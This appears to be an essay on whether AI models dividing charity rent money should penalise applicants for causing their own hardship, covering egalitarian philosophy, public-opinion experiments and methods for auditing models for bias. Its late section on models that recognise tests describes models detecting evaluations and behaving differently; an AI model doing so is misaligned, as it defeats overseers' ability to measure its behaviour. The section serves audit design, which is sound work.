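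The fired tenant has a harder conversation. Asked why the job ended, the tenant writes, "I was drinking and missed shifts." The model asks whether the tenant could have stopped. If the tenant just says yes, the award goes down. If the tenant says no, the model asks how long the drinking has gone on, what treatment the tenant has tried and who can confirm it. The tenant mentions that the drinking began after a child's death, which strengthens the claim. Someone with the same history who writes "I'd rather not go into that" gets less money for keeping it private.

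With a neutral model, each tenant would answer questions about how much they owe, to whom and by what date. These questions are still somewhat painful, but tenants can answer them well without having to show that they are incompetent or ill.

Wolff distinguishes shame from two other harms, both of which Firth mentions. People who must keep justifying their claims may feel that nobody trusts them, and officials often treat claimants rudely. A patient, courteous chatbot could remove the rudeness. It would do less about the distrust, since it would still check their stories, and nothing about the shame of what they have to admit.

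Firth thinks Wolff is wrong about an ideal egalitarian society. She argues that people feel shame only when they believe they lack a quality that affects their value as a person in some deep way. Citizens of an ideal egalitarian society would not believe that marketable talent affects anyone's value in that way, so they could report having little of it without shame. *Shameless luck egalitarians* makes a similar argument and adds that any shame remaining in a less than ideal society would not undermine egalitarian commitments.

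Even if Firth is right, her argument does little for the two tenants. They live in a society where, as she admits, many people are ashamed of lacking talent. She also limits her argument to natural talents, not traits of character such as diligence, so it might cover the laid-off tenant's slowness with a scanner but not the fired tenant's drinking. She finds it much less alarming that a lazy person might be ashamed to claim benefits. She notes that some disclosures are less embarrassing to the right listener, such as a doctor, and a machine might be such a listener. But she doubts that this helps with shame, which people can feel when nobody is watching.

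Luck egalitarians can also reply by counting the shame as a harm. Arneson, who wants people to have equal opportunity for welfare, can say that his own theory forbids humiliating interviews because they reduce the welfare of people who are already badly off. Wolff himself later considered whether officials could use sensitive interviews combined with counselling. These replies show that the objection is mainly to asking people about fault. If the fund already had a letter from the employer, a model could take fault into account without asking another question, and only an argument like Anderson's would still apply.

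### If nobody ultimately deserves anything

Some philosophers would reject the $700 and $300 split on the more radical ground that nobody is responsible in the way that deserving less would require. Strawson's version, which he calls the Basic Argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), starts from the claim that people do what they do because of the way they are. The tenant drank because of certain desires, habits and strength of will. To be truly responsible for the drinking, the tenant would have to be responsible for having that character, at least in some respects. That would mean having chosen it, and people can only choose a character using preferences and values they already have. The tenant would have to have chosen those too, using still earlier preferences, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible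 for what they do.

Galen Strawson accepts that people can change, as Lukk's sober tenant has. But he argues that how strongly someone wants to change, and how far they succeed, depend on what heredity and experience have already made them. He adds that chance can't make people responsible for how they turn out, because nobody is responsible for random events.

Strawson means a responsibility so deep that, if people had it, he writes, it would at least make sense to suppose that they could justly go to heaven or hell for what they had done. A critic could reply that justifying a $400 difference in rent money takes only ordinary responsibility, such as knowing that the job was at risk and being able to act on that knowledge. This is roughly the view of compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

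Derk Pereboom's best-known argument is aimed at compatibilists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes one of its four cases, in which neuroscientists program a man named Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. Plum can generally regulate his actions by moral reasons, but in this case his selfish reasoning causes him to decide to kill someone named White. Many people feel that Plum isn't to blame. Pereboom then asks what relevant difference there is between Plum and someone whose genes and upbringing had the same effect. Compatibilists either insist that Plum is responsible, which many people find hard to believe, or look for a difference, such as the fact that neuroscientists intended the result. The dispute is still open, so a company that built its model on Pereboom's conclusion would be taking a side.

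Pereboom denies only what he calls basic desert, where someone deserves blame or praise just because they did something knowing it was right or wrong, and not because blaming or praising them would do any good. Denying basic desert would rule out both a penalty for the drinking and a bonus for steady work. The charity wouldn't have to make equal payments, though, since one tenant may still need more than the other. Denying it also changes what luck egalitarianism implies. If nobody is responsible for anything in the relevant sense, all bad luck is brute luck, and the fired tenant has as good a claim to compensation as the laid-off one.

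The encyclopedia also attributes a more modest scepticism to Gideon Rosen, on which people may sometimes be responsible in the sense that matters for desert, but we lack sufficient grounds to say so in any particular case. This is a better argument for neutral models than Strawson's, because it needs no theory of the self and fits how little a model knows about either tenant.

A common objection to scepticism about desert is that it would rule out praise along with blame. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, accept that nobody basically deserves praise. They cite Albert Einstein, who told an interviewer in 1929, "I claim credit for nothing." But they point out that we can still call Einstein exceptionally original, because this describes him without implying that he deserves a reward. We can also thank a small child for a kindness without thinking the child is praiseworthy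 in the basic sense. A model could therefore tell the sober tenant that 30 days without a drink is good news and encourage them to continue, but it couldn't offer extra rent money as a reward they deserve.

Someone who wants to keep more praise than this could argue that praise and blame require different abilities, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility raises. Those who favour neutrality for Anderson's or Wolff's reasons can avoid the problem, since neither argument depends on denying that people deserve things.

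### Who asked the model to judge

Someone may be right that a neighbour caused their own trouble and still not be entitled to hold it against them. Philosophers say such a person lacks standing. A sister who has lent the tenant money has some standing to bring up the drinking. A benefits official has a different kind of standing, because a legislature wrote the rule about misconduct and the worker can appeal against the decision.

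The company that trains a model has neither kind. The tenant hasn't wronged it, citizens didn't elect it, and the tenant may not know whose model the charity uses. If the company's staff decide during training how much a history of drinking should count, they are settling a question about what citizens owe one another, and any mistake will recur wherever a charity uses the model.

Part of this argument comes from Anderson, who writes about the state, not companies. She denies that even a democratic state may judge how responsibly its citizens have lived. Her argument applies less securely to companies. It would be strange if a company could do to citizens what their own government may not, but part of her complaint is that the state turns private disdain into official truth. Private bodies often favour some people over others without insulting anybody, as a charity for laid-off miners does,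 and a company could say that its model merely adds one more private opinion.

I don't think that answer works when the company's opinion helps determine who keeps a home, especially if many charities and agencies use the same model. People would then find that opinion nearly as hard to escape as an official one. Anderson also counts businesses that serve the public as part of civil society, where she thinks everyone must be able to take part as an equal.

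The argument from standing also counts against some forms of neutrality, because a company that trains its model always to split money equally, or always to toss a coin, has decided how other people's money should be spent. The argument supports giving no verdict or applying a rule that the charity has published. It allows equal shares and lotteries only if the charity has chosen them. If the charity asks the model to consider fault, the argument gives no reason to refuse, although Anderson and Wolff would still have reasons to criticise the charity.

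### Fairness, conduct and free-riding

Critics of neutrality say equal treatment is itself a contested view of justice. A luck egalitarian could argue that giving each tenant $500 unfairly ignores the laid-off tenant's years of reliable work.

Defenders of neutrality should concede that their view isn't neutral between theories of justice. Anderson openly defends one theory against another. In *Podium*, a newspaper extract from a lecture, Wolff (1999) grants much of the critics' case. He retells Aesop's fable of the grasshopper who sings all summer and begs the ants for grain in winter, and says it is very hard to see that she has any claim in justice to a share. He still opposes a welfare system that makes everyone prove they are not grasshoppers, because it divides and humiliates people.

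This makes the dispute partly about how much respect should weigh against fairness. *Social Justice and Equality* rejects Wolff's way of weighing the two because justice must come first in the design of institutions. On that view, a defender of unconditional aid has to show that luck egalitarian fairness itself fails to treat disadvantaged citizens with equal respect. Anderson tries to show this. Wolff's argument relies on the weaker claim that respect sometimes matters more than fairness, but anyone who thinks fairness always takes priority will reject that claim.

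Another complaint is that neutral models would ignore conduct that people rightly care about. Brown's *If We Value Individual Responsibility, Which Policies Should We Favour?* lists respect among the reasons for promoting individual responsibility, since expecting people to answer for their own lives acknowledges their competence. A model that treated the drinking as something that had just happened to the tenant could be condescending. But a model can discuss the drinking frankly with a tenant who raises it and still leave it out of the award. Brown's point rules out a habit of never mentioning people's choices, but neutrality doesn't require that habit.

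The worry about free-riding is more practical. If the fund pays whatever the cause of the trouble, careful people may end up supporting careless ones, and some people may become less careful. Anderson replies that a society can limit its help either by covering only losses that were not people's own fault or by covering only certain goods and leaving people to bear their other losses. She prefers the second. A smoker would get treatment for lung cancer, but no compensation for the misery of being in hospital or the reproaches of relatives. Similarly, a month's rent is worth less to the fired tenant than the job, wages and perhaps a year of unemployment benefits they lost.

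She doesn't want to support everyone unconditionally, either, and rejects Van Parijs's basic income because it would go even to able-bodied people who would rather surf than work. She would let a decent income depend on working, provided that people are able to work and can find a job. She also argues that conditional help rewards people for presenting themselves as helpless. If applicants learned that a model gave more to people who seemed blameless, many would presumably tell a story that made them seem so, and the least truthful might receive the most.

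Anderson's reply is less convincing for a fund that can't guarantee anything. When $700 will save only one home, the careful tenant may lose the money to the careless one on a coin toss, and the fact that both have suffered other losses does little to make up for that. A charity can reduce the problem by limiting everyone to one grant a year, but that doesn't help it choose between two first-time applicants.

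### Room for forward-looking reasons

None of the four policies lets a model reduce an award as a penalty it devised itself. They differ in how much they let the charity or its model consider the future.

| Policy | Where forward-looking reasons can enter |
|---|---|
| No verdict | The model can report facts such as the court date, and staff decide how much they matter |
| Equal shares | Only in the decision to use equal shares, or in the conditions for applying |
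| Lottery | In the conditions for entry, or in the odds if the charity gives up equal chances |
| Published rule | Wherever the rule mentions them |

Caruso and Pereboom welcome such reasons, and Anderson accepts many of them too. She would tax cigarettes to cover the cost of treating smokers, because smokers then pay in advance and nobody loses treatment later. But she rejects incentives that work by letting people fall into destitution. Wolff's objection also applies to some questions about the future, since being asked "How likely are you to start drinking again?" can be as humiliating as being asked about the past. He and Anderson might also dislike a chatbot that tried to improve a tenant's character, even if Pereboom could justify it.

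Forward-looking reasons can even count against neutrality. Caruso and Pereboom describe a view, defended by Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas, that we should go on judging what people deserve because the practice as a whole has good effects, such as deterring wrongdoing. Someone who held this view could want a responsibility-sensitive model without believing in basic desert. Whether they should want one depends on how such models affect people's behaviour.

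The hardest case is a forecast based on past fault. Suppose a charity's records show that 80% of tenants who lost their jobs in layoffs are still in their homes six months after a grant, compared with 50% of those who lost their jobs through drinking, and that nobody keeps their home without a grant. The charity repeatedly has to choose between one tenant of each kind, with money for a single grant. Always picking the laid-off tenant saves 80 homes per 100 choices, while tossing a fair coin saves 65. A lottery weighted by the forecasts would give the laid-off tenant a chance of about 62% and save about 68 homes.

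A rule that maximises the number of homes saved makes no reference to desert, but the fired tenant loses every time under it. Caruso and Pereboom's scepticism is no reason to object to that in principle. Defenders of neutrality who care more about how the charity treats each person could let the model consider what the landlord will accept and when the court will sit, but forbid it to use the drinking even as evidence. On these figures, they would then have to accept 15 more lost homes in every 100 choices to give both tenants an equal chance.

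## The case for following the judgments of the public or the institution in charge

A company chooses a contested theory of justice whether it trains a model to weigh fault or to ignore it. Some people think the model should instead reflect the judgment of someone with a better right to decide. That could be the public or the institution responsible for the decision, and the two often disagree.

### Two different authorities

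The argument for following the public is that people who live under a system of aid, and who pay for it through taxes or donations, have a legitimate claim to shape it that a developer's staff lack. A model that followed the public would divide the charity's $1,000 roughly as a representative sample of people would after reading the same two requests. Researchers can collect such judgments, and have already done so on who should get a kidney.

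The argument for following the institution is that it is accountable. The charity's trustees know why donors gave the money and how much of it is left, and they have to answer for what they do with it. A tenant can ask them for their rule and complain to them about it. If the decision followed the average of a survey instead, the tenant would have no one to appeal to.

Suppose the trustees have decided to pay whoever has the earliest court date, and the fired tenant's date comes first. A model that follows the institution pays the fired tenant. If most people would favour the laid-off tenant, a model that follows the public pays the laid-off tenant instead, and the trustees lose control of their own fund. But the public looks like the better guide if the trustees adopt a cruel rule, such as refusing anyone who has ever had a drinking problem, because a model that simply follows the institution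 has no reason to object unless the rule is illegal.

"Following the institution" can also mean two things. A model could apply the trustees' written rules or learn from their staff's past decisions. If staff have quietly turned away drinkers whom the rules would have let in, a model that learned from those decisions will turn them away too. When a tenant talks to a general-purpose chatbot, there may be no institution in charge except the developer, so the public is the only outside authority.

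### What people look at when they judge

The psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory describes these judgments as a sequence. An observer who sees a person in trouble looks for the cause, then considers whether the person could have controlled it. If so, the observer holds the person responsible, feels anger and tends to withhold help. If not, the observer feels sympathy and tends to help. Lack of talent tends to draw sympathy because it is beyond a person's control, even though it lies within them, while lack of effort draws anger. On this theory, an observer may be angry with the fired tenant at first but soften on learning that the tenant is severely dependent on alcohol.

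Weiner and colleagues tested the idea in 1988 by asking people about disabling conditions. Participants thought most of the conditions were equally permanent, but they supported job training more for people with visual or mobility impairments than for people with HIV/AIDS (recounted in Thorp and Larner, 2024, *Responsibility for impairment shapes the perceived deservingness of welfare claimants with disabilities*). Weiner's team attributed this difference to the behaviour people associated with HIV. Other psychologists later argued that hostility to gay people also played a part, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to beliefs about control.

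The sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed the best-known account of how people in Western countries judge welfare claimants in 2000, and control is one of its five criteria. The definitions below follow *R.I.C.E* (Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues, 2020), and the examples are hypothetical.

| Criterion | People favour claimants who... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | did not cause their own need | A worker whose factory closed, over one who walked out |
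| Attitude | seem grateful and compliant | A claimant who thanks the official, over one who demands payment |
| Reciprocity | have contributed, or are trying to | Someone who paid taxes for 20 years, over someone who never has |
| Identity | seem to belong to the same group as the person judging | A neighbour born in the country, over a recent immigrant |
| Need | have nothing else to live on | A parent with no savings, over someone with a year's wages in the bank |

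Surveys fairly reliably find that people consider the elderly most deserving, followed by sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants.

A developer who wanted a model to follow the public would have to decide whether to include all five criteria. Few charities would openly use national origin to decide who gets rent money, and a model that rewarded gratitude would encourage the servility that Tawney saw as a threat to equality. If the developer dropped national origin and gratitude, the model would follow only the parts of public opinion that the developer found respectable.

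The criteria are also hard to separate. Knotz and colleagues point out that van Oorschot drew them from earlier findings rather than a theory, and that researchers measure them inconsistently, with some studies treating looking for work as evidence about control and others as reciprocity. They propose four criteria instead: past contributions, identity, control over the original cause, and effort to get out of trouble. These fit Lukk's sober tenant better, who did badly on control but is now making an effort.

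### Three ideals of a fair split

Economists have measured a narrower judgment more precisely, in experiments where two workers do the same task and one gets all the money, either for performing better or by luck. A spectator with no stake in the result may then move some of the money to the other worker. Egalitarians always split the money equally, and libertarians always leave all of it with the winner. Meritocrats split it equally if the winner was decided by luck, but let the better performer keep more if the winner was decided by performance.

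The three ideals come apart as luck's share in the outcome rises. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, asked 1,170 Americans to judge pairs of workers. For some of them, the winner was settled with probability q by a coin toss and otherwise by performance. A coin toss picks the better worker half the time, so the better worker wins with probability π = 1 − q/2. Let f be the share of the money that a spectator thinks fair for the weaker performer. A spectator who can't see who performed better, but wants to get as close as possible to the fair split, should move this fraction of the money from the winner to the loser:

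r = πf + (1 − π)(1 − f)

The first term covers the case where the loser really was the weaker performer and should get f. The second covers the case where the better worker lost and should get the rest. For an egalitarian, f is one half, so r is always one half. For a strict meritocrat, who thinks the better worker should have everything, f is zero and r equals q/2. Libertarians fall outside the formula because they don't care who performed better. With $6 at stake, the three would move these amounts:

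| Chance that a coin toss decided | Egalitarian | Strict meritocrat | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $3 | $1.50 | $0 |
| 100% | $3 | $3 | $0 |

A milder meritocrat, who thinks the weaker performer should get a third, would move $2, $2.50 and $3.

The formula also implies that a meritocrat who knows little should behave much like an egalitarian. A strict meritocrat who is only 60% sure that the winner performed better should move 40% of the money. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behavior* (Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2019) reports this tendency towards equality in laboratory experiments, with support from two population surveys in the United States and Norway. If the same reasoning applies to rent money, a model that has read three sentences about each tenant could follow a meritocratic public's judgments faithfully and still split the fund almost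 equally.

### How many people hold each ideal

Most of these studies show each spectator only one pair of workers, which isn't enough to identify that person's ideal. Instead, they estimate how many people hold each ideal by comparing groups. The share of egalitarians is the percentage of spectators who split the money equally after a real contest, and the share of libertarians is the percentage who move nothing after a coin toss. If 80% of one group favour the winner of a contest and 40% of another favour the winner of a coin toss, the difference of 40 percentage points is the share of meritocrats.

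*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) compared four samples of the American public with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, most of whom wanted to become managers.

| | Egalitarian | Libertarian | Meritocratic | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, lowest and highest of four samples | 9–17% | 9–40% | 37–60% | 9–31% |
| MBA students | 10% | 23% | 23% | 44% |

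The ranges for the public are wide, although all four samples come from the same country. Depending on the survey, a developer would conclude that libertarians are rare or that they slightly outnumber meritocrats. Many of the unclassified students were weak meritocrats, who moved more money after a coin toss than after a contest but still let the lucky winner keep more than the loser.

The students also accepted more inequality overall. After a coin toss, they left an average gap equivalent to about $2.60 of the $6, compared with about $1.75 for the public. They left a much larger gap when the loser gained only 50 cents for every dollar the winner gave up. The same loss made almost no difference in the one sample of the public that faced it. If people who run institutions, such as charity trustees, tend to think like these MBA students, a model that follows institutions will be less generous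 to the unlucky than one that follows the public.

Countries differ too. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison in which the United States and Norway had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. The same economists then ran a version of the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Meritocrats were more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per person, and were quite rare in China and India. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing money that people had gained by chance. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the disagreement between countries is largely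 about whether inequality caused by luck is fair.

The Chinese result may partly reflect how people respond to being asked. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, ran a redistribution experiment in China and France to examine whether Chinese respondents reject merit or are reluctant to choose. Either could lead a respondent to leave the money where it is. A company whose model serves all these countries would have to decide whether to follow each public separately or some mixture of them, and the surveys don't show which it should do.

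These experiments also have little bearing on the fired tenant. They show what people think a winner may keep, and nobody in them faces eviction or has caused their own trouble. Experiments on welfare claimants are closer to the tenant's situation.

### When public judgment carries prejudice

The main objection to following the public's judgments is that they contain prejudice. In *Social class bias in welfare sanctioning judgements*, de Vries, Reeves and Geiger (2022) asked a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom about a claimant who had lost a job, had been on benefits for three months and seemed to be losing motivation. The claimant had just missed a second compulsory meeting and blamed a bad cold, a letter that never arrived or a very late bus. Respondents said whether the claimant should be sanctioned, which meant temporarily losing their benefits.

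The researchers randomly varied the claimant's background. Some respondents read about a child of architects who lived in a suburban home. Others read about a child of a plumber and a school kitchen assistant who lived in a flat. The rest read about someone on a council estate (housing originally owned by a local authority) whose parents were both long-term unemployed. In the analysis of 1,402 people, 58% wanted to sanction the architects' child, 58% the plumber's child, and 72% the claimant from the council estate. The claimant's ethnicity and gender made no apparent difference.

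De Vries and colleagues also asked people for their reasons and used software to sort the answers by topic. Respondents who read about the council estate were less likely to give the claimant the benefit of the doubt, for instance by accepting the excuse or suggesting depression, and they wrote more often about a lack of effort. So class changed what people believed about the claimant's responsibility, rather than adding a penalty to an otherwise fair judgment of it. Every version of the story included the remark about motivation, so the bias may depend on that remark.

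Thorp and Larner's own experiments show a different problem. They asked 3,393 people in Wales and 1,707 in Scotland about a 28-year-old man whose brain injury left him unable to work. They varied the cause of the injury (complications at birth, a high-speed motorcycle accident or illegal drug use) and the man's name (David or Khalid). In Wales, they also described Khalid as an immigrant from Yemen. Respondents rated, on seven-point scales, how responsible the man was for his injury and how much he deserved financial help from the government.

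In Wales, respondents rated David's responsibility 4.4 points higher when drugs had caused his injury than when he had had it since birth. In both countries, people who held the man more responsible thought he deserved less, although his need was the same. The effect of his name was smaller and less consistent. In Wales, people thought Khalid was less deserving than David when the injury had been present since birth, perhaps because they suspected that his family had moved to get benefits. In Scotland, where only the name changed, the differences were negligible.

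The drugs result is not necessarily prejudice. Few people would defend a penalty for having unemployed parents, but a luck egalitarian could defend some reduction for an injury that followed from a free choice. The result does conflict with the official standard, since, as Thorp and Larner note, officials are in theory supposed to decide disability claims by need. A model that followed the Welsh public would count the drugs against the man, and one that followed the official standard would not. The case for following the official standard is stronger, because claimants can find out what it is and challenge a decision that departs from it, and citizens who think drug users should get less can campaign to change it.

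Following the institution doesn't remove prejudice altogether. British officials may refer claimants for a sanction if they miss a meeting without "good reason", and somebody has to decide whether a late bus counts. De Vries and colleagues studied the public, not officials, but think it highly likely that officials share the bias. If so, a model trained on past sanction decisions would learn it.

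### Correcting for known bias

Defenders of public judgment can reply that a developer should correct the biases that researchers have found. The developer could collect judgments about claimants without mentioning their parents or where they live. Respondents might then guess these details, but telling them more about what happened would help, because people rely less on stereotypes when they have specific information about a person. More information is only a partial remedy, since respondents in the sanctions experiment were given a specific excuse and still treated it differently depending on the claimant's class.

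Correcting people's judgments works best when they would recognise the mistake as their own. In a second version of the experiment on luck, Preuss and colleagues multiplied each worker's output by a randomly assigned number, which gave some workers an unfair advantage. Spectators moved 23.3% of the money on average, compared with 27.6% when a coin toss might have decided the winner. They underestimated how often a small advantage lets the weaker worker win. When the researchers told them the odds, the difference shrank. A model that calculated the odds correctly would apply the spectators' own idea of fairness better than they did.

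Other differences are harder to classify. In the sanctions experiment, 70% of respondents wanted to sanction a 19-year-old and 56% wanted to sanction a 55-year-old, a gap about as large as the one for class. It could reflect a stereotype that young people are lazy, or the view that older workers have contributed more and so deserve more patience. To decide whether to remove the gap, the developer has to judge how much contribution should count, which is the kind of judgment that following the public was meant to avoid.

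### Using rules that people have debated

Rules debated in advance could also replace quick answers about individuals. Before seeing any applications, the charity's trustees or a panel of citizens could discuss how much the cause of an applicant's trouble should matter, then publish their rule with reasons. Anyone who wanted to penalise applicants for their parents' unemployment would have to propose it openly. Some homelessness services already rank applicants with a published scoring system.

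This suits the rent fund because its trustees can write a rule and revise it. But vague terms such as "good reason" allow prejudice to return, and precise rules can be intrusive. If a late bus counts only when the bus company confirms the delay, officials have less discretion, but the claimant has to collect the kind of evidence Wolff objected to. The result also depends on who takes part, since trustees who thought like the MBA students would write a different rule from a panel drawn at random.

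### Representing disagreement

A model could also report the disagreement instead of settling it. It might tell the trustees that one common view favours $500 each and another favours $700 for the laid-off tenant, and explain what each view assumes about the drinking. The trustees would then decide, taking public opinion into account without being bound by it.

If the model has to divide the money itself, it must combine many views into one number, and the result depends heavily on the method. In the four American samples that Preuss and colleagues compared, the average gap that spectators left between winner and loser after a coin toss was equivalent to about $1.80 of the $6, but the median was only about 30 cents. Most people wanted a nearly equal split, and a minority who left the winner with much more pulled up the average. A model trained to match the average would therefore produce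 a split that few people had chosen, while one trained to match the median would ignore the minority. Training on people's ratings may also amplify majority views, making the minority even harder to represent.

Reporting disagreement is least useful in a private conversation. A chatbot helping the fired tenant write to the landlord has no trustees to consult, and the tenant gains nothing from hearing how many strangers would give them less.

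## How to test a model for desert judgments

Whichever view someone takes, they need to know whether a model gives people less for having caused their own trouble. A defender of neutrality wants to detect this penalty, a luck egalitarian wants to know its size, and trustees want to know whether the model departs from their rule. The usual method comes from research on discrimination. For at least fifty years, social scientists have sent out matched applications for jobs and housing that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models. The study took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and similar details so that every applicant appeared as both a man and a woman of each of four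 races. Models then rated each version from 1 to 5.

An audit for desert judgments changes a cue about a person's responsibility instead of their name. Real letters to a rent fund would be unsuitable, because people who lost jobs through drinking probably differ from laid-off people in their savings, debts and many other ways.

### Writing the prompts

The auditor first chooses a decision, such as how much rent money to award, and can draw conclusions only about that decision. The auditor then writes pairs of letters. Lukk's letters had a fixed opening and closing, and only the paragraph about the cause changed between versions.

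Even one changed phrase, such as "fired for drinking," conveys more than fault, because it also bears on the tenant's benefits and on how long the next job may last. To isolate the effect of fault, both letters should state that the tenant owes $900, has no savings or other income, and starts a new job on the first of the month. The instructions should add that the charity has no rule about causes, so that entitlement doesn't affect the decision, and that it pays each tenant only once and in confidence, which weakens any worry that payment would create bad incentives.

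The model's answers may not reflect these statements, so the auditor has to check. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to name the race and gender of each invented applicant, and the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. An auditor testing for desert judgments can ask the model, in separate sessions, how much each tenant needs, how likely each is to be housed in six months, and how far each could have avoided losing the job. Only the answers to the last question should differ between the tenants. If the model puts the laid-off tenant's chances of being housed at 80% and the fired tenant's at 60%, the tenants' prospects aren't equal in the test.

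Sometimes no wording can fully separate fault from prospects. A tenant who lost a job through drinking and now has excellent prospects is unusual, and the model may give the tenant credit for the details that make the story believable, such as treatment and 30 sober days. The auditor can then give the laid-off tenant a comparable achievement, or report that fault and prospects remain partly mixed.

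### Choosing the form of answer

| Form of answer | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one letter at a time | Whether the cue matters when nobody is competing | A small penalty, if both tenants get the top score |
| Ranking | Who comes first | Whether the preference is strong or trivial |
| Dividing a sum | The size of the gap in dollars | A preference, if the model falls back on equal shares |
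| Forced choice | Who gets help when only one can | Indifference, unless a coin toss is an option |
| Free text | Tone, advice and stated reasons | Small differences that whoever codes the replies overlooks |

Results from rating, ranking and dividing a fund aren't interchangeable. In Lukk's test, some race effects changed direction between rating and ranking. The arithmetic differs too. When a fund is divided between two tenants, moving $200 from one to the other widens the gap between them by $400.

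### A worked example

Suppose a charity's model reads one letter at a time and can award up to $3,000. All the figures here are invented. The auditor writes four versions of each letter, combining two causes with two levels of prospects, and gets these average awards:

| | Good prospects | Poor prospects | Cost of poor prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cause | $2,600 | $2,200 | $400 |
| Own fault | $2,300 | $1,700 | $600 |
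| Cost of fault | $300 | $500 | |

Fault lowers the award by $300 when prospects are good and by $500 when they are poor, an average of $400. Poor prospects lower it by $400 or $600, an average of $500. An auditor who compared only a laid-off tenant who has a new job with a fired tenant who has none would find a difference of $2,600 − $1,700 = $900. Reporting all of it as desert would give a figure more than double the average effect of fault.

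A careless comparison can also hide the penalty for fault. If the laid-off tenant had poor prospects and the fired tenant had good ones, the fired tenant would get $100 more. The model would then look lenient towards people at fault, even though it gives them less than blameless people with the same prospects.

Fault costs a tenant $200 more when prospects are poor, which the averages don't show. The model may judge people more harshly when they are both to blame and hard to help, or it may take "poor prospects" to mean something worse for a drinker. The auditor's separate question about each tenant's chances would help distinguish these explanations. Until that check is done, it is premature to attribute the $400 effect of the fault cue to desert.

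### Repeating the test and comparing it with people

Running one letter many times shows only how consistently the model responds to that letter. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials but calculated margins of error from the number of moral dilemmas, at most 18 per comparison. In the invented example, suppose the $400 gap is an average over 20 stories, with a standard deviation of $600 between stories. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about $120 to $680, however many times the auditor repeats each story. With 80 stories, it would narrow to about $270 to $530.

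For yes-or-no decisions, McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, uses only the pairs where the answer flips. If a model approves only the laid-off tenant in 60 of 500 pairs and only the fired tenant in 20, the approval rates differ by 8 percentage points. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven among the 80 flips would occur far less than once in a thousand audits.

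To compare a model with people, researchers should give both the same prompts. Lukk compared models with a pattern from earlier surveys and had no sample of people dividing the same money. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, made a more direct comparison by reusing questions about kidney transplants from an earlier study of people. They treated each session with a model as one participant and ran ten sessions per condition. But a model often gives the same answer in most sessions, so ten sessions provide less information than ten people would. The comparison matters most to those who want models to follow the public. A defender of neutrality would object to a $400 penalty even if people imposed a larger one.

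### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in real use if it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which were which. The reported score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Asking may itself raise suspicion, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

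Models seldom mention being tested in the reasoning they write before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of the 15 models studied mentioned it less than 5% of the time in every condition. This is only weak evidence that models don't notice tests, since a model can notice one without writing that down. When models mention being tested often, the results may become unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

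Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's answers. Some evidence suggests that prompts resembling familiar bias tests do change them. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender. Lukk compared obvious prompts, where only the names differed, with disguised ones, where the stories differed as well. The average gap between racial groups was $36 with the obvious prompts and $121 with the disguised ones. The models may have recognised the test, or they may have reacted to a familiar pattern from training without inferring its purpose. Equal shares may also be the right answer when only a name differs, but that doesn't explain why the gap grew in the disguised prompts.

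Models seldom gave equal shares to requests that differed in the cause of need, even when the prompts were obviously tests, so recognizing a test doesn't currently seem to hide much of a model's desert judgment. That could change if developers started training models on pairs like the two tenants.

An auditor can disguise the comparison by rotating causes across stories, so that no prompt contains a matched pair:

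| | Shop worker | Driver | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Laid off | Quit | Fired for drinking |
| Prompt 2 | Quit | Fired for drinking | Laid off |
| Prompt 3 | Fired for drinking | Laid off | Quit |

Every cause appears once with every tenant, so differences between the tenants cancel out when the auditor averages over the three prompts. Statisticians call this arrangement a Latin square, and Lukk used larger versions of it. Realistic detail also helps reveal bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that instructions against bias worked in simple hiring tests but failed once the prompts included company names, descriptions of company culture and limits on how many candidates to accept. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12%.

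### Order and wording

Some models favour whichever option comes first. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), moving a hotel from first to fifth place in a list lowered its chance of being recommended by 3.7 percentage points on average, but one model favoured first place by about 26 points. Order can have a larger effect when models choose between two texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that, across 27 runs of such choices, order determined the choice in 8% to 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%.

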